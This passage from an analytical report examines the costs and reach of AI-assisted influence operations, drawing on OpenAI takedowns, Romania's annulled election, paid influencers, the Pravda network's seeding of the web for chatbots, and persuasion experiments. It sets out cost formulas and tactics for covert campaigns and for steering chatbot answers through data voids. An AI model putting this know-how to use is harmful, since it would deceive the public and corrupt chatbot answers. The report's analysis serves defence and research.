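The ranking also favours some kinds of political message over others. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of visibility on Twitter before it became X, reviews two earlier experiments. In one, Twitter's own researchers and outside academics gave some users in a group of about two million a feed in time order. The ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, though the researchers found no sign that it favoured extreme groups. In the other, the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other side, and users didn't necessarily prefer them.

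A newer study in *Nature* found that X's algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). If that still holds, an operation posing as an activist may get more unpaid reach on X than one posing as a newspaper. That would be a disadvantage for networks like CopyCop that have invested in hundreds of fake news sites.

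### More posts, more chances

Most posts fail, but a few spread very widely, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. The volume argument for cheap text is that if every post has a small chance of spreading widely, an operator who can afford more posts gets more chances.

If each post has a chance *q* of spreading widely, the chance that at least one of *n* posts does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

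Suppose *q* is one in 10,000. The costs use Musser's prices of 44 cents, 12.1 cents and 0.24 cents a post.

| Posts | Chance of at least one success | By hand | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $440 | $121 | $2.40 |
| 10,000 | 63% | $4,400 | $1,210 | $24 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | $44,000 | $12,100 | $240 |

Including the cost of accounts weakens the argument. If the posts come from carefully built personas that last a month, each post costs another 11 cents, and 10,000 unreviewed posts cost $1,124 instead of $24.

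The formula also assumes that each post succeeds or fails independently, which is rarely true within one campaign. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the public cares about the treaty, and that each post then has a one-in-1,000 chance of spreading. If the public doesn't care, no post spreads. The average chance per post is still one in 10,000, but the campaign's chance of at least one success cannot exceed 10%, however many posts it publishes. When a platform finds posts that share a topic, a style and a set of accounts, it also tends to remove them together.

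For comparison, the Chinese state unit that OpenAI exposed had a success rate below 0.3%, even if 300 shares or comments count as a success.

### When everybody posts more

Users have limited time, so a feed can't make every post popular. Suppose people publish 10 million equally good posts a day, and 1,000 of them spread widely. A campaign that publishes 1,000 posts a day can expect one to spread widely every ten days, on average. With AI, the same campaign might publish 100 times as much, or 100,000 posts a day.

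| Who multiplies output by 100 | Campaign's posts | All posts | Campaign's expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.1 |
| This campaign alone | 100,000 | 10.1 million | 9.9 |
| 100 campaigns of the same size | 100,000 | 19.9 million | 5.0 |
| Everybody | 100,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 |

The first campaign to automate gains a much larger share of attention, but if everybody automates, its share returns to what it was. Its 100,000 unreviewed posts cost $240, compared with $440 for the 1,000 it used to write by hand. Each post is over 99% cheaper, but the campaign saves less than half of its writing bill because it publishes 100 times as many. People who still write their own posts lose the most, because their share of attention shrinks by a factor of 100.

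Real feeds lie somewhere between these rows. Ordinary users also have access to AI, but most have no reason to post 100 times as much as before. X's opening for unknown authors is a clear case of fixed supply, since each feed has only one such place, no matter how many new posts compete for it.

Platforms can also reduce the reach of repeated posts. On X, an author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps about 44%, and later ones fall towards 25%. A separate step then spaces out similar posts. Mick found a stricter rule in the December code, though X had not switched it on. Under that rule, if ten accounts posted the same image, a user would see only the highest-scoring copy.

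Such a rule would reduce manufactured consensus more than reach. Different users could still see different copies, so the image might get as many viewers as before. But the ministry created the farmers so that a user would see ten of them share the image, and the rule would prevent that. Rules against exact copies matter less now that a model can word every post differently, so the effect would depend heavily on how well a platform recognises a reworded message.

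Comments avoid part of this contest because they can reach the audience of the post above them. X has started to act against automated comments. Its December code includes 30-day labels for "fast reply spam" and "llm slop", and a label for posts that fish for replies. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with that last label, though Mick couldn't confirm that the change was live.

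### Six posts from one prompt

Reach can depend heavily on which account posts a message, and the volume argument ignores this. OpenAI's Rybar case, which the company named "Fish Food", suggests how large the difference can be. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Views ranged from 57, on an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, on one with more than 600,000 followers. OpenAI thought the gap was probably due to follower counts.

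The same model wrote all the posts at the same moment for the same user, so AI authorship can't explain the gap of more than 2,600 to one between them. It also didn't prevent one of them from reaching a large audience.

Six posts can't establish much more than that. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, so something else contributed too, perhaps the wording, the time of posting or luck. Nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random, and an operator might well give the best one to the biggest account. Large accounts also tend to be older and may pay for a subscription. OpenAI counted the followers on 26 January 2026, and the numbers may have been different on the day of each tweet. Some of the views could also be fake, since fake views on X are very cheap.

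A proper test would randomly assign the same texts to many accounts and compare their reach. X could do this with its own data, but an outside researcher would need to control hundreds of accounts with real followers.

Even for the tweet with 57 views, a reviewed draft at 12.1 cents cost $2.12 per thousand views, less than the $3.16 that Doppelganger paid for advertisements. Without review, the text cost about 4 cents per thousand. In theory, an operator could ignore popularity and add up small audiences. Matching Doppelganger's 15.2 million showings would take about 267,000 such posts, which 100 accounts posting 20 times a day could publish in 133 days.

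But one person can account for many views. If each account's posts keep reaching the same 57 readers, the whole effort reaches 5,700 people, each of whom sees more than 2,600 posts from one account. Advertising can keep reaching new people, but an account with 827 followers mostly can't. The text in "Fish Food" cost almost nothing, and the scarce asset was the account with 600,000 followers.

### Data Center Bandwagon

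Another operation planned to combine unpaid posts with advertising. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. For a campaign OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", they generated short comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted them on X, next to links to real news stories about the power market.

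The users also uploaded a work report on how to build influence on Facebook. It described a "dual-track" approach in which everyday personas would gain followers through unpaid posts while advertisements brought in more. The operators would keep testing topics, formats and audiences.

Advertising makes such tests far easier. An operator must show each version about 12,000 times to tell a response rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4%. For each version, that takes more than 200 posts at 57 views per post, or $38 of advertising at Doppelganger's price. An operator could use small ad purchases to learn what works and then publish more of it for free.

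OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. That is weak evidence against the dual-track plan, because OpenAI describes posts on X and reports no Facebook advertisements, so the operators may never have carried out the paid half of the plan.

OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres to train and run its models, and it benefits if objections to those centres look like Chinese propaganda. In its report, OpenAI calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership. Its main evidence is what users typed into ChatGPT, which outsiders can't inspect. Still, OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting existing concerns about energy prices, and a company trying to exaggerate the threat would probably not have reported that the campaign failed. The operation is no reason to doubt the sincerity of Americans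 who complain about their electricity bills.

### When the platform pays the poster

Some people who flood feeds with AI content have no political client, because the platforms pay them. Facebook, YouTube and X all have programmes that pay creators for popular content. A post pays for itself once

views > cost of the post ÷ payment per view

At an invented rate of 10 cents per thousand views, a post written by hand needs 4,400 views to break even, an AI draft with a reviewer needs 1,210, and an unreviewed one needs 24. At that rate, the "Fish Food" tweet, with 57 views, would have earned a profit of a third of a cent. Programmes that pay for views usually require a minimum audience first, so the main obstacle is getting admitted.

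In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Half of the pages had more than 81,000 followers. One AI-generated image drew 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook sometimes recommended such images to people who didn't follow the pages, and many commenters didn't seem to realise that the images were artificial.

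The owners of these pages mostly wanted money or popularity. Some sent readers to websites full of advertisements, and others sold products that didn't exist. The pages are good evidence that mass-produced AI content can win unpaid reach, but weaker evidence about political campaigns, because their pictures of improbable sculptures and lonely birthdays weren't meant to change anyone's mind.

By 2025 the business had grown on YouTube too. Kapwing, a video-editing software company, examined 15,000 of the world's most popular channels for its *AI Slop Report* and found 278 that published only low-quality AI videos. Those channels had collected 63 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their income at $117 million a year. When its researchers opened a new account, 104 of the first 500 short videos YouTube showed them were AI-generated.

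Platforms have responded mainly by withholding money. In July 2025 Meta announced that accounts that repeatedly reused other people's content would lose access to payments for a time and get less reach. The same month, YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos don't qualify for payment. Neither rule bans AI content as such. Both should discourage people who post for income, but a ministry that pays its own staff doesn't need the platform's money.

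The spam trade can still help a political campaign by producing accounts that already have an audience. OpenAI found a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" in a Russian-linked operation it named "No Bell". The page was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggested to OpenAI that the operators had acquired it from an unrelated supplier. But the campaign's most popular page had only about 3,000 followers.

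### Romania's annulled election

The most serious claim that an operation exploited a recommendation feed comes from Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence documents about a campaign for Georgescu on TikTok. Two days later, shortly before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

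The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 dated from 2016 and had hardly posted until 11 November. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 within a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The French government agency VIGINUM, which investigates foreign interference online, concluded in February 2025 that coordinated comments and hashtags had helped push Georgescu's name into TikTok's recommendations, and that paid influencers had added their own audiences. The coordinated comments and hashtags would imitate the early interest that feeds respond to. The court also mentioned AI, but the public evidence is mostly about accounts, hashtags and influencers, not AI-written text.

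Georgescu received about 2.1 million votes. The $381,000 would work out to 18 cents per vote if it had produced all of them, or $18 per vote if it had produced 1% of them. Nobody has shown which figure is closer to the truth, and other supporters may have spent money that investigators didn't find.

In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party with its own candidate. The party denied that it had meant to promote Georgescu. Some of what looked like a foreign operation may have begun as a domestic campaign that went wrong.

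TikTok's statements appear to conflict. The company reported removing a network of more than 27,000 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that promoted Georgescu and a far-right party. But it told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign, according to correspondence published in February 2026 by the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee. Both statements could be true if the accounts belonged to a commercial seller that worked for several customers. The committee opposes European regulation of American platforms, and TikTok had a reason to play down the problem because the Commission had opened formal proceedings against it over the election.

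The declassified documents compared the campaign to Russian methods but did not prove that Russia had run it. Romanian prosecutors went further in September 2025, when they sent Georgescu to trial over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and described a Russian online campaign. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had warned in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. It also noted how hard it is to prove that online campaigning changed a result.

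Romania repeated the election in May 2025 and barred Georgescu from running. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 41% in the first round and then lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan. Simion's first-round share was almost twice Georgescu's, while TikTok was under close scrutiny. Much of the demand for a far-right candidate was probably real, although the 2024 campaign may have determined which candidate benefited.

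## Getting news outlets, influencers and chatbots to carry the message

An account with 600,000 followers usually takes years to build, and few campaigns have one. The alternative is earned reach, which means getting someone who already has an audience to carry the message. The message also gains some trust this way, because people who would ignore a stranger's tweet may believe the same claim in a news outlet they read every day.

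Ben Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale and later joined OpenAI, argued in 2024 that AI lets operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution, or getting the content to an audience (Michigan Public, 2024).

Earned reach has no standard price. A campaign pays staff to pitch articles, creates fake people with believable credentials, and sometimes pays salaries or fees. If these efforts succeed, the campaign can save a lot on advertising. In the invented treaty campaign, a newspaper column reached 30,000 people. Reaching them with advertisements at five cents a person would have cost $1,500.

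### "Dark Clark"

In October 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but part of it targeted politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI placed it in category 5 of the Breakout Scale, making it the first operation the company had disrupted at that level.

The rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators say they emailed schools in May 2026 from a fake address in the name of Lima's education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from the country, according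 to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

The hoax needed little more than an email address, some letters and a knowledge of what angers Poles. The schools, the journalists and the politician then spread it without being paid. But the rating is based on the reaction of that one politician, who is far-right and probably needed little persuading to oppose admirers of Bandera.

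The operation also ran a much more expensive project, the Social Research Center, which claimed to be a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators controlled the centre through an invented woman called Mia Clark, in whose name they hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. The evidence suggests that the researchers didn't know they were working for Russians. They interviewed experts and wrote reports, and OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research.

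If the centre employed three people at $1,000 a month for a year (invented figures), each of those 60 articles cost $600. A language model could have written them for cents, but the salaries also paid for real people with real names, who could ask an expert for an interview and believe in what they were doing, as a model can't. The Internet Research Agency's operators used a similar method in 2020, when they posed as an independent news outlet.

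The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

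The reports are an unreliable record of success because the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. They also claimed activities that investigators had linked to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of Prigozhin's organisation. One was a fabricated story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. OpenAI couldn't establish whether Politology ran "Dark Clark". Lautman cites leaked documents, published by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, describing how Politology's staff recruited journalists and paid local outlets to publish stories. So some reach that appears earned is actually bought, and outsiders seldom learn the price.

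Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI for paperwork helped get the operators caught. They saved a few hours of report writing but gave OpenAI a description of the whole operation, including the parts that involved no AI.

### "Bogus Bylines"

An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report depended much more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries, and offered small and medium-sized outlets articles under their names, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 published or syndicated articles in about a dozen outlets. The first appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

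OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm working for a client, but couldn't identify the firm.

The same operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. This makes the case a rare comparison of two channels with the same staff, the same model and much the same subject:

| | Placed articles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Almost 100 articles | Batches of short comments |
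| Who supplied the audience | About a dozen outlets | Nobody in particular |
| Response | One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | Few likes, views or replies |
| Breakout Scale | Category 4 | Category 2 |

The split rating comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and it has observed that those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

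The pattern is plausible, but the ratings can't prove it, because a placed article scores higher by definition, even if few people read it. Follower counts are also a weak substitute for readers, because a follower may never see a particular article. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that the outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers also had about 355,000 on X and 544,000 on Instagram. If 1% of the Facebook followers saw an article (a made-up share), it reached almost 20,000 people, which is still far more than a comment with no replies is likely to reach.

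Some of the outlets also did little to vet the writers. One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, is a stronger example of an outlet accepting the invented authors' work. NBC News found at least 21 articles there by four of them, according to NPR. The outlet has since removed their author pages.

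Russian operators had created a fictitious journalist called "Alice Donovan" by 2017, so the method is older than ChatGPT. Linvill thinks AI still made a real difference, because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English good enough for legitimate outlets. If so, AI lowered the cost of each article and raised the share that editors accepted.

### An invented academic and borrowed professors

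The Russian-linked operation "No Bell" used an academic's name to place articles in news outlets, as the Iranians did with the names of seven journalists. It used ChatGPT to write long commentaries that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. News websites in several African countries published many of them as the work of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway.

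OpenAI found Godsin's name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him. His photograph matched one that a law student in St Petersburg had apparently posted in the 2010s. The articles included local stories, such as accusations that a German arms manufacturer used its South African subsidiary to avoid export controls. An African editor has more reason to publish a commentator who writes about local disputes than one who only attacks Ukraine.

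The operation's Facebook pages did badly, and three of the newer ones had almost no followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of category 4 only because of the articles. As in the Iranian case, the operators were better at getting editors to publish their work than at attracting an audience to their own accounts, but nobody has published how many people read the Godsin articles.

The International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute promoted by the Russian accounts that OpenAI banned, used the names of real scholars. It called itself an expert community based in Israel and claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles checked, all linked to the institute's experts on its website, were copied from elsewhere. One, about migration policy, carried the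 name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The institute also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it, according to CFR's *the influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

The copied research surrounded the material the operators actually wanted to spread, which included a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia, along with polemical reports on France, Germany and the European Union. The operators used ChatGPT to promote the site and to reply to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, but not to write the reports. Some articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

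Typical posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, though the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of category 3. Borrowed names therefore made the institute look respectable but didn't bring it an audience. Fukuyama's readers had no reason to visit a site he had nothing to do with, whereas Godsin's articles appeared on sites that already had readers.

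### What AI saved, and what still took people

| Operation | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" | Internal reports, some forged documents and audio scripts | Hired and paid researchers, who produced original work |
| "Bogus Bylines" | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | Kept up seven identities and dealt with outlets |
| "No Bell" | Wrote articles and social media posts | A manager edited drafts and gave detailed feedback |
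| Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies and logos | Built the site, copied articles, and perhaps attended conferences |

The last entry is uncertain. OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute in article submissions and at conferences, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

In "No Bell" the manager's feedback means that somebody was reading the drafts closely, unlike at CopyCop. An article has to get past an editor, so an operator can't simply publish whatever the model produces. The cost of one published article is roughly

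cost per published article = (W + S)/r + I/n

where *W* is the cost of writing an article, *S* is the cost of sending it to an editor, *r* is the share that editors accept, *I* is the cost of inventing the author, and *n* is the number of articles published under that name. The formula assumes that the operator throws away a rejected article. An operator who offers it to another outlet pays less.

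Suppose an article costs $100 to write and $5 to pitch, editors accept one in five, and an invented author costs $700 to build. "Bogus Bylines" published about 14 articles per author. With these figures, all invented except the last, each published article costs

(100 + 5)/0.2 + 700/14 = 525 + 50 = $575

If AI reduces writing to $10 and pitching to $1, the price falls to $105. At 30,000 readers an article, the price per thousand readers drops from about $19 to $3.50, close to the $3.16 that Doppelganger paid per thousand showings of its advertisements. For about the same money, the operator gets a full article under a trusted outlet's name instead of a glance at an advertisement.

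AI makes a larger difference here than with a fake account's posts, because the operator has to write five articles to get one published. But this calculation applies only to outlets that accept free articles from strangers. Large newspapers can be far more selective, and using a model to write the articles doesn't overcome that.

### Influencers with a contract

Influencers have audiences that already like them, and they usually charge for access to those audiences. American court documents contain some of the best data on prices. In September 2024 prosecutors in New York charged two employees of RT, Russia's state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to break the law on registering foreign agents. According to the indictment, RT had secretly sent about $9.7 million to a Tennessee company, which news organisations identified as Tenet Media, to publish videos by American political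 commentators.

One commentator's contract offered $400,000 a month for four videos a week, plus a $100,000 signing bonus. Another contract offered $100,000 per video. About $8.7 million went to the production companies of three commentators. For comparison, all of Project Lakhta spent about $1 million a month.

The company published nearly 2,000 videos, which got more than 16 million views on YouTube, or about 8,000 per video. RT paid about $600 per thousand views, roughly 190 times what Doppelganger paid per thousand showings. The views were expensive, but this gap exaggerates the difference in value because the count excludes other platforms and a viewer may watch a video for an hour.

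RT also had limited control over what it bought. Most of the videos dealt with American domestic disputes, which the prosecutors considered useful to Russia because they deepened divisions. According to the indictment, one of the RT employees also directly asked the company to blame Ukraine and the United States for the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024. The commentators said they had been deceived about where the money came from, and prosecutors did not charge them. RT had hidden behind an invented European investor with a one-page biography, so the false identity cost very little compared with the fees.

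Governments can also pay influencers through openly registered firms. A 2025 filing under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act covered a $900,000 programme for Israel's foreign ministry with 14 to 18 influencers. The magazine *Responsible Statecraft* estimated from the budget that each post cost between $6,143 and $7,372. A post at that price would need about two million views to match Doppelganger's cost per thousand.

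Anyone can look up who is paying for a registered contract, but people who see the post may not know unless the influencer tells them. A model could write the script for a few cents, but AI saves very little on any of these contracts because the fee pays for the influencer to read the script out and for access to their followers.

### Filling the web for chatbots

Some campaigns publish articles in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Companies train language models on text from the web, so a claim that appears on many pages may end up in the model. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question, then base the answer on the pages they find. Search is faster because a chatbot can pick up an article published the same morning.

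The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the nonprofit suggested that the operators were writing for AI models. Rewriting an article on a rented graphics processor costs half a cent, so 3.6 million rewrites would cost about $18,000.

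NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its staff tested each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request written as if from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of the 450 answers, and 56 of the 450 (12%) linked to the network's articles.

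Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in an August 2025 study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The references appeared mostly where reliable sources had written little about the claim, a gap known as a data void. The team concluded that such gaps explained the results better than successful manipulation of the models.

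The two tests' results differ much more on repeated claims (33% against 5%) than on links to the network (12% against 8%). The wording of the questions probably explains much of the first gap, since two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were loaded. Wording also seemed to matter in a 2025 test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in which chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in roughly a tenth of their answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and roughly a quarter of their answers to malicious ones. A chatbot can pick up a false claim from RT or from a politician, so repeating it doesn't prove that the Pravda network had any influence. NewsGuard also sells its ratings to AI companies, which gives it a financial interest in the problem.

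The explanations are compatible, though. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will often be the first to fill a data void. If it has the only page that answers an unusual question, a chatbot can repeat its claims even if the network had no influence over the model's training.

The value of that depends on how many people ask such questions, which none of these tests measured. If 100,000 people a year asked about claims in data voids (an invented number) and 5% got a false answer, $18,000 would buy 5,000 false answers at $3.60 each. At NewsGuard's rate of 33%, each false answer would cost 55 cents. Developers have since replaced the models in all three tests, so the percentages are poor estimates for the chatbots people use in December 2026.

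Other clients will pay far more for the same goal. In September 2025 an American firm, Clock Tower X, registered a four-month, $6 million contract to work for Israel. Most of the work was content for young people on social media, with a target of at least 50 million views a month. At that target, the full fee comes to about $30 per thousand views. The contract also called for websites and content that would affect how GPT models framed their answers.

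### What would make borrowed audiences more expensive

Editors can reject more articles or check who wrote them, and AI changes which one hurts an operator more. The table uses the invented figures from the calculation above.

| | Written by hand | Written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Editors accept one in five, 14 articles per author | $575 | $105 |
| Editors accept one in ten | $1,100 | $160 |
| Outlets expose each author after two articles | $875 | $405 |

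When people wrote the articles, a stricter editor added $525 to the cost of each accepted article. With AI, the same strictness adds only $55, because a rejected article costs so little to write. Exposing the author early adds $300 in both cases. An outlet that wants to deter these operations should therefore put less effort into judging the prose and more into checking that the writer is a real person.

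The checks can be quick. Searching for Godsin in the Norwegian research database would have raised doubts within minutes. X's information about the Hoskins account showed that it connected through an Android app from West Asia, and Instagram placed its Hoskins account in Iran. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name "Michael Harrison", another of the seven, had already surfaced in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. If outlets shared such names with each other, they would catch invented authors sooner.

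Small outlets often lack the staff to check contributors' identities, which is partly why they accept free articles. Strict checks would also shut out some genuine writers. A dissident may need a pseudonym, and a young freelancer may have no university or employer to confirm who they are. An outlet could let writers use a pseudonym as long as an editor knows their identity.

Identity checks would not have stopped the Social Research Center, because its researchers were real people. The researchers would have had to ask who was paying them, as would the commentators who worked for Tenet Media. Disclosure laws help mainly by creating a penalty. They can't make influencers reveal a client they don't know about, but they give careful influencers a reason to ask and let prosecutors demand the bank records. A client can still offer enough money to discourage questions. Properly checking an investor's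 one-page biography would have cost very little compared with payments of $400,000 a month.

AI companies can stop their chatbots from using known propaganda sites. A ban on the Pravda network alone would be cheap to get around, since 150 new web addresses at about $10 each cost $1,500. A chatbot could instead give less weight to new and unknown sites, which would also hurt honest small publishers, or tell the user that it found no reliable source for a claim. Telling the user directly addresses data voids and doesn't require the company to identify every hostile website.

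Neither would catch an article that a real outlet published under an invented journalist's name. If chatbots become better at ignoring sites like Pravda's, an article in a respectable publication will be worth more to a campaign, because the same text can reach both the outlet's readers and the chatbot's users.

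## Whether cheap text changes minds

Putting a message on someone's screen, through an advertisement or a trusted outlet, doesn't mean that they read it or believe it. A campaign gains an opinion only if the person reads the message, finds it convincing and still agrees when it counts, for instance on polling day. Across everyone who sees the message, the persuasion effect is roughly

persuasion effect = share who read it × effect on those readers × share of the effect that lasts

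Suppose that 10% of the people who see a farmer's post in the treaty campaign read it, that reading it moves their opinions by five points on average, and that 40% of that change lasts until the vote. The persuasion effect per person who sees the post is then 0.1 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, a fifth of the effect assumed in the ministry's original budget.

Researchers know far more about how AI-written text affects its readers than about how many people read it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments pay people to read or chat, so nearly everyone receives the message and only acceptance varies. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure".

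### AI articles and real propaganda

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace a propagandist. They started with six short articles from covert campaigns that had probably originated in Iran or Russia. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original, plus three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, and had it write three new articles on the same topic. Musser's figure of 16 usable articles out of 18 comes from this experiment.

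In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics. They also rated the main claims on the other four topics without reading about them, and these ratings served as the control.

| What people read on the topic | Agreed with the main claim | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
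| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| The best of three such articles on each topic | 52.7% | 28.3 |

The last row overstates how persuasive AI text would be in a real campaign. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best articles, but an operator wouldn't have those results. Picking articles this way also favors those that scored well by chance.

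These effects are all very large for political persuasion, probably because of the kind of claims tested. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the Mexican border, which few readers would have heard before or had any reason to doubt. Accepting an unfamiliar claim is also easier than changing one's mind about immigration, and participants answered the survey right after reading the article.

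### How bad the text can be

Mediocre text persuades almost as well as good text. Text that readers can't follow, or that misses its subject, hardly persuades anyone.

The real propaganda used for comparison with GPT-3 contained typos and grammatical errors. Only 52% of readers thought it well written and 39% found it trustworthy, but it still nearly doubled agreement with its claims. The unselected GPT-3 articles had 17% less effect, and about half of that gap came from two articles that never made the intended claim. The averages imply that those two scored about 19 points lower than the other articles on the same topics, which is almost the whole effect of a successful article.

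A human reviewer would have caught both failures, but in Musser's example, reviewing every draft makes the text 50 times as expensive. Discarding the failures in this study raised the average effect by only 11%, because GPT-3 seldom failed.

A larger experiment found the same divide between adequate and useless text. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25,982 American adults about one of ten policies, such as abolishing the electoral college. Before answering, a control group read nothing, while the others read one message of about 200 words, written by a person or by one of 24 language models. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points.

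Larger models did better, but by less and less. The researchers measured size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and fitted the line

effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion)

By this formula, a model ten times as large is about 2.9 points more persuasive. Another curve, which fitted the data better and flattened sooner, predicts a gain of less than one point from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion, and only 1.25 points from 300 billion to 30 trillion. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single rented graphics processor, already did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the strongest in the test. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

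To find out why size helped, the researchers gave each message one point for readable English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the right side. Models that averaged two points or fewer had no measurable effect on opinion. Between 2.5 and 3 points, persuasiveness rose steeply. Once the researchers allowed for this score, a model's size no longer predicted how persuasive it was. Message length and emotional or moral language didn't predict it either. The scores weren't assigned at random, so they could reflect some other quality that affects persuasiveness, but the pattern fits the two failed GPT-3 articles.

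Even a small open-weight model now passes such a test easily, so operators like those behind CopyCop lose little persuasive power by using one. The readers who rated DC Weekly's articles for Wack and colleagues also found those published before the switch to AI about as convincing as those published after it. A better model can't make a 200-word post much more persuasive, though it can save an operator money by producing fewer drafts that have to be rejected.

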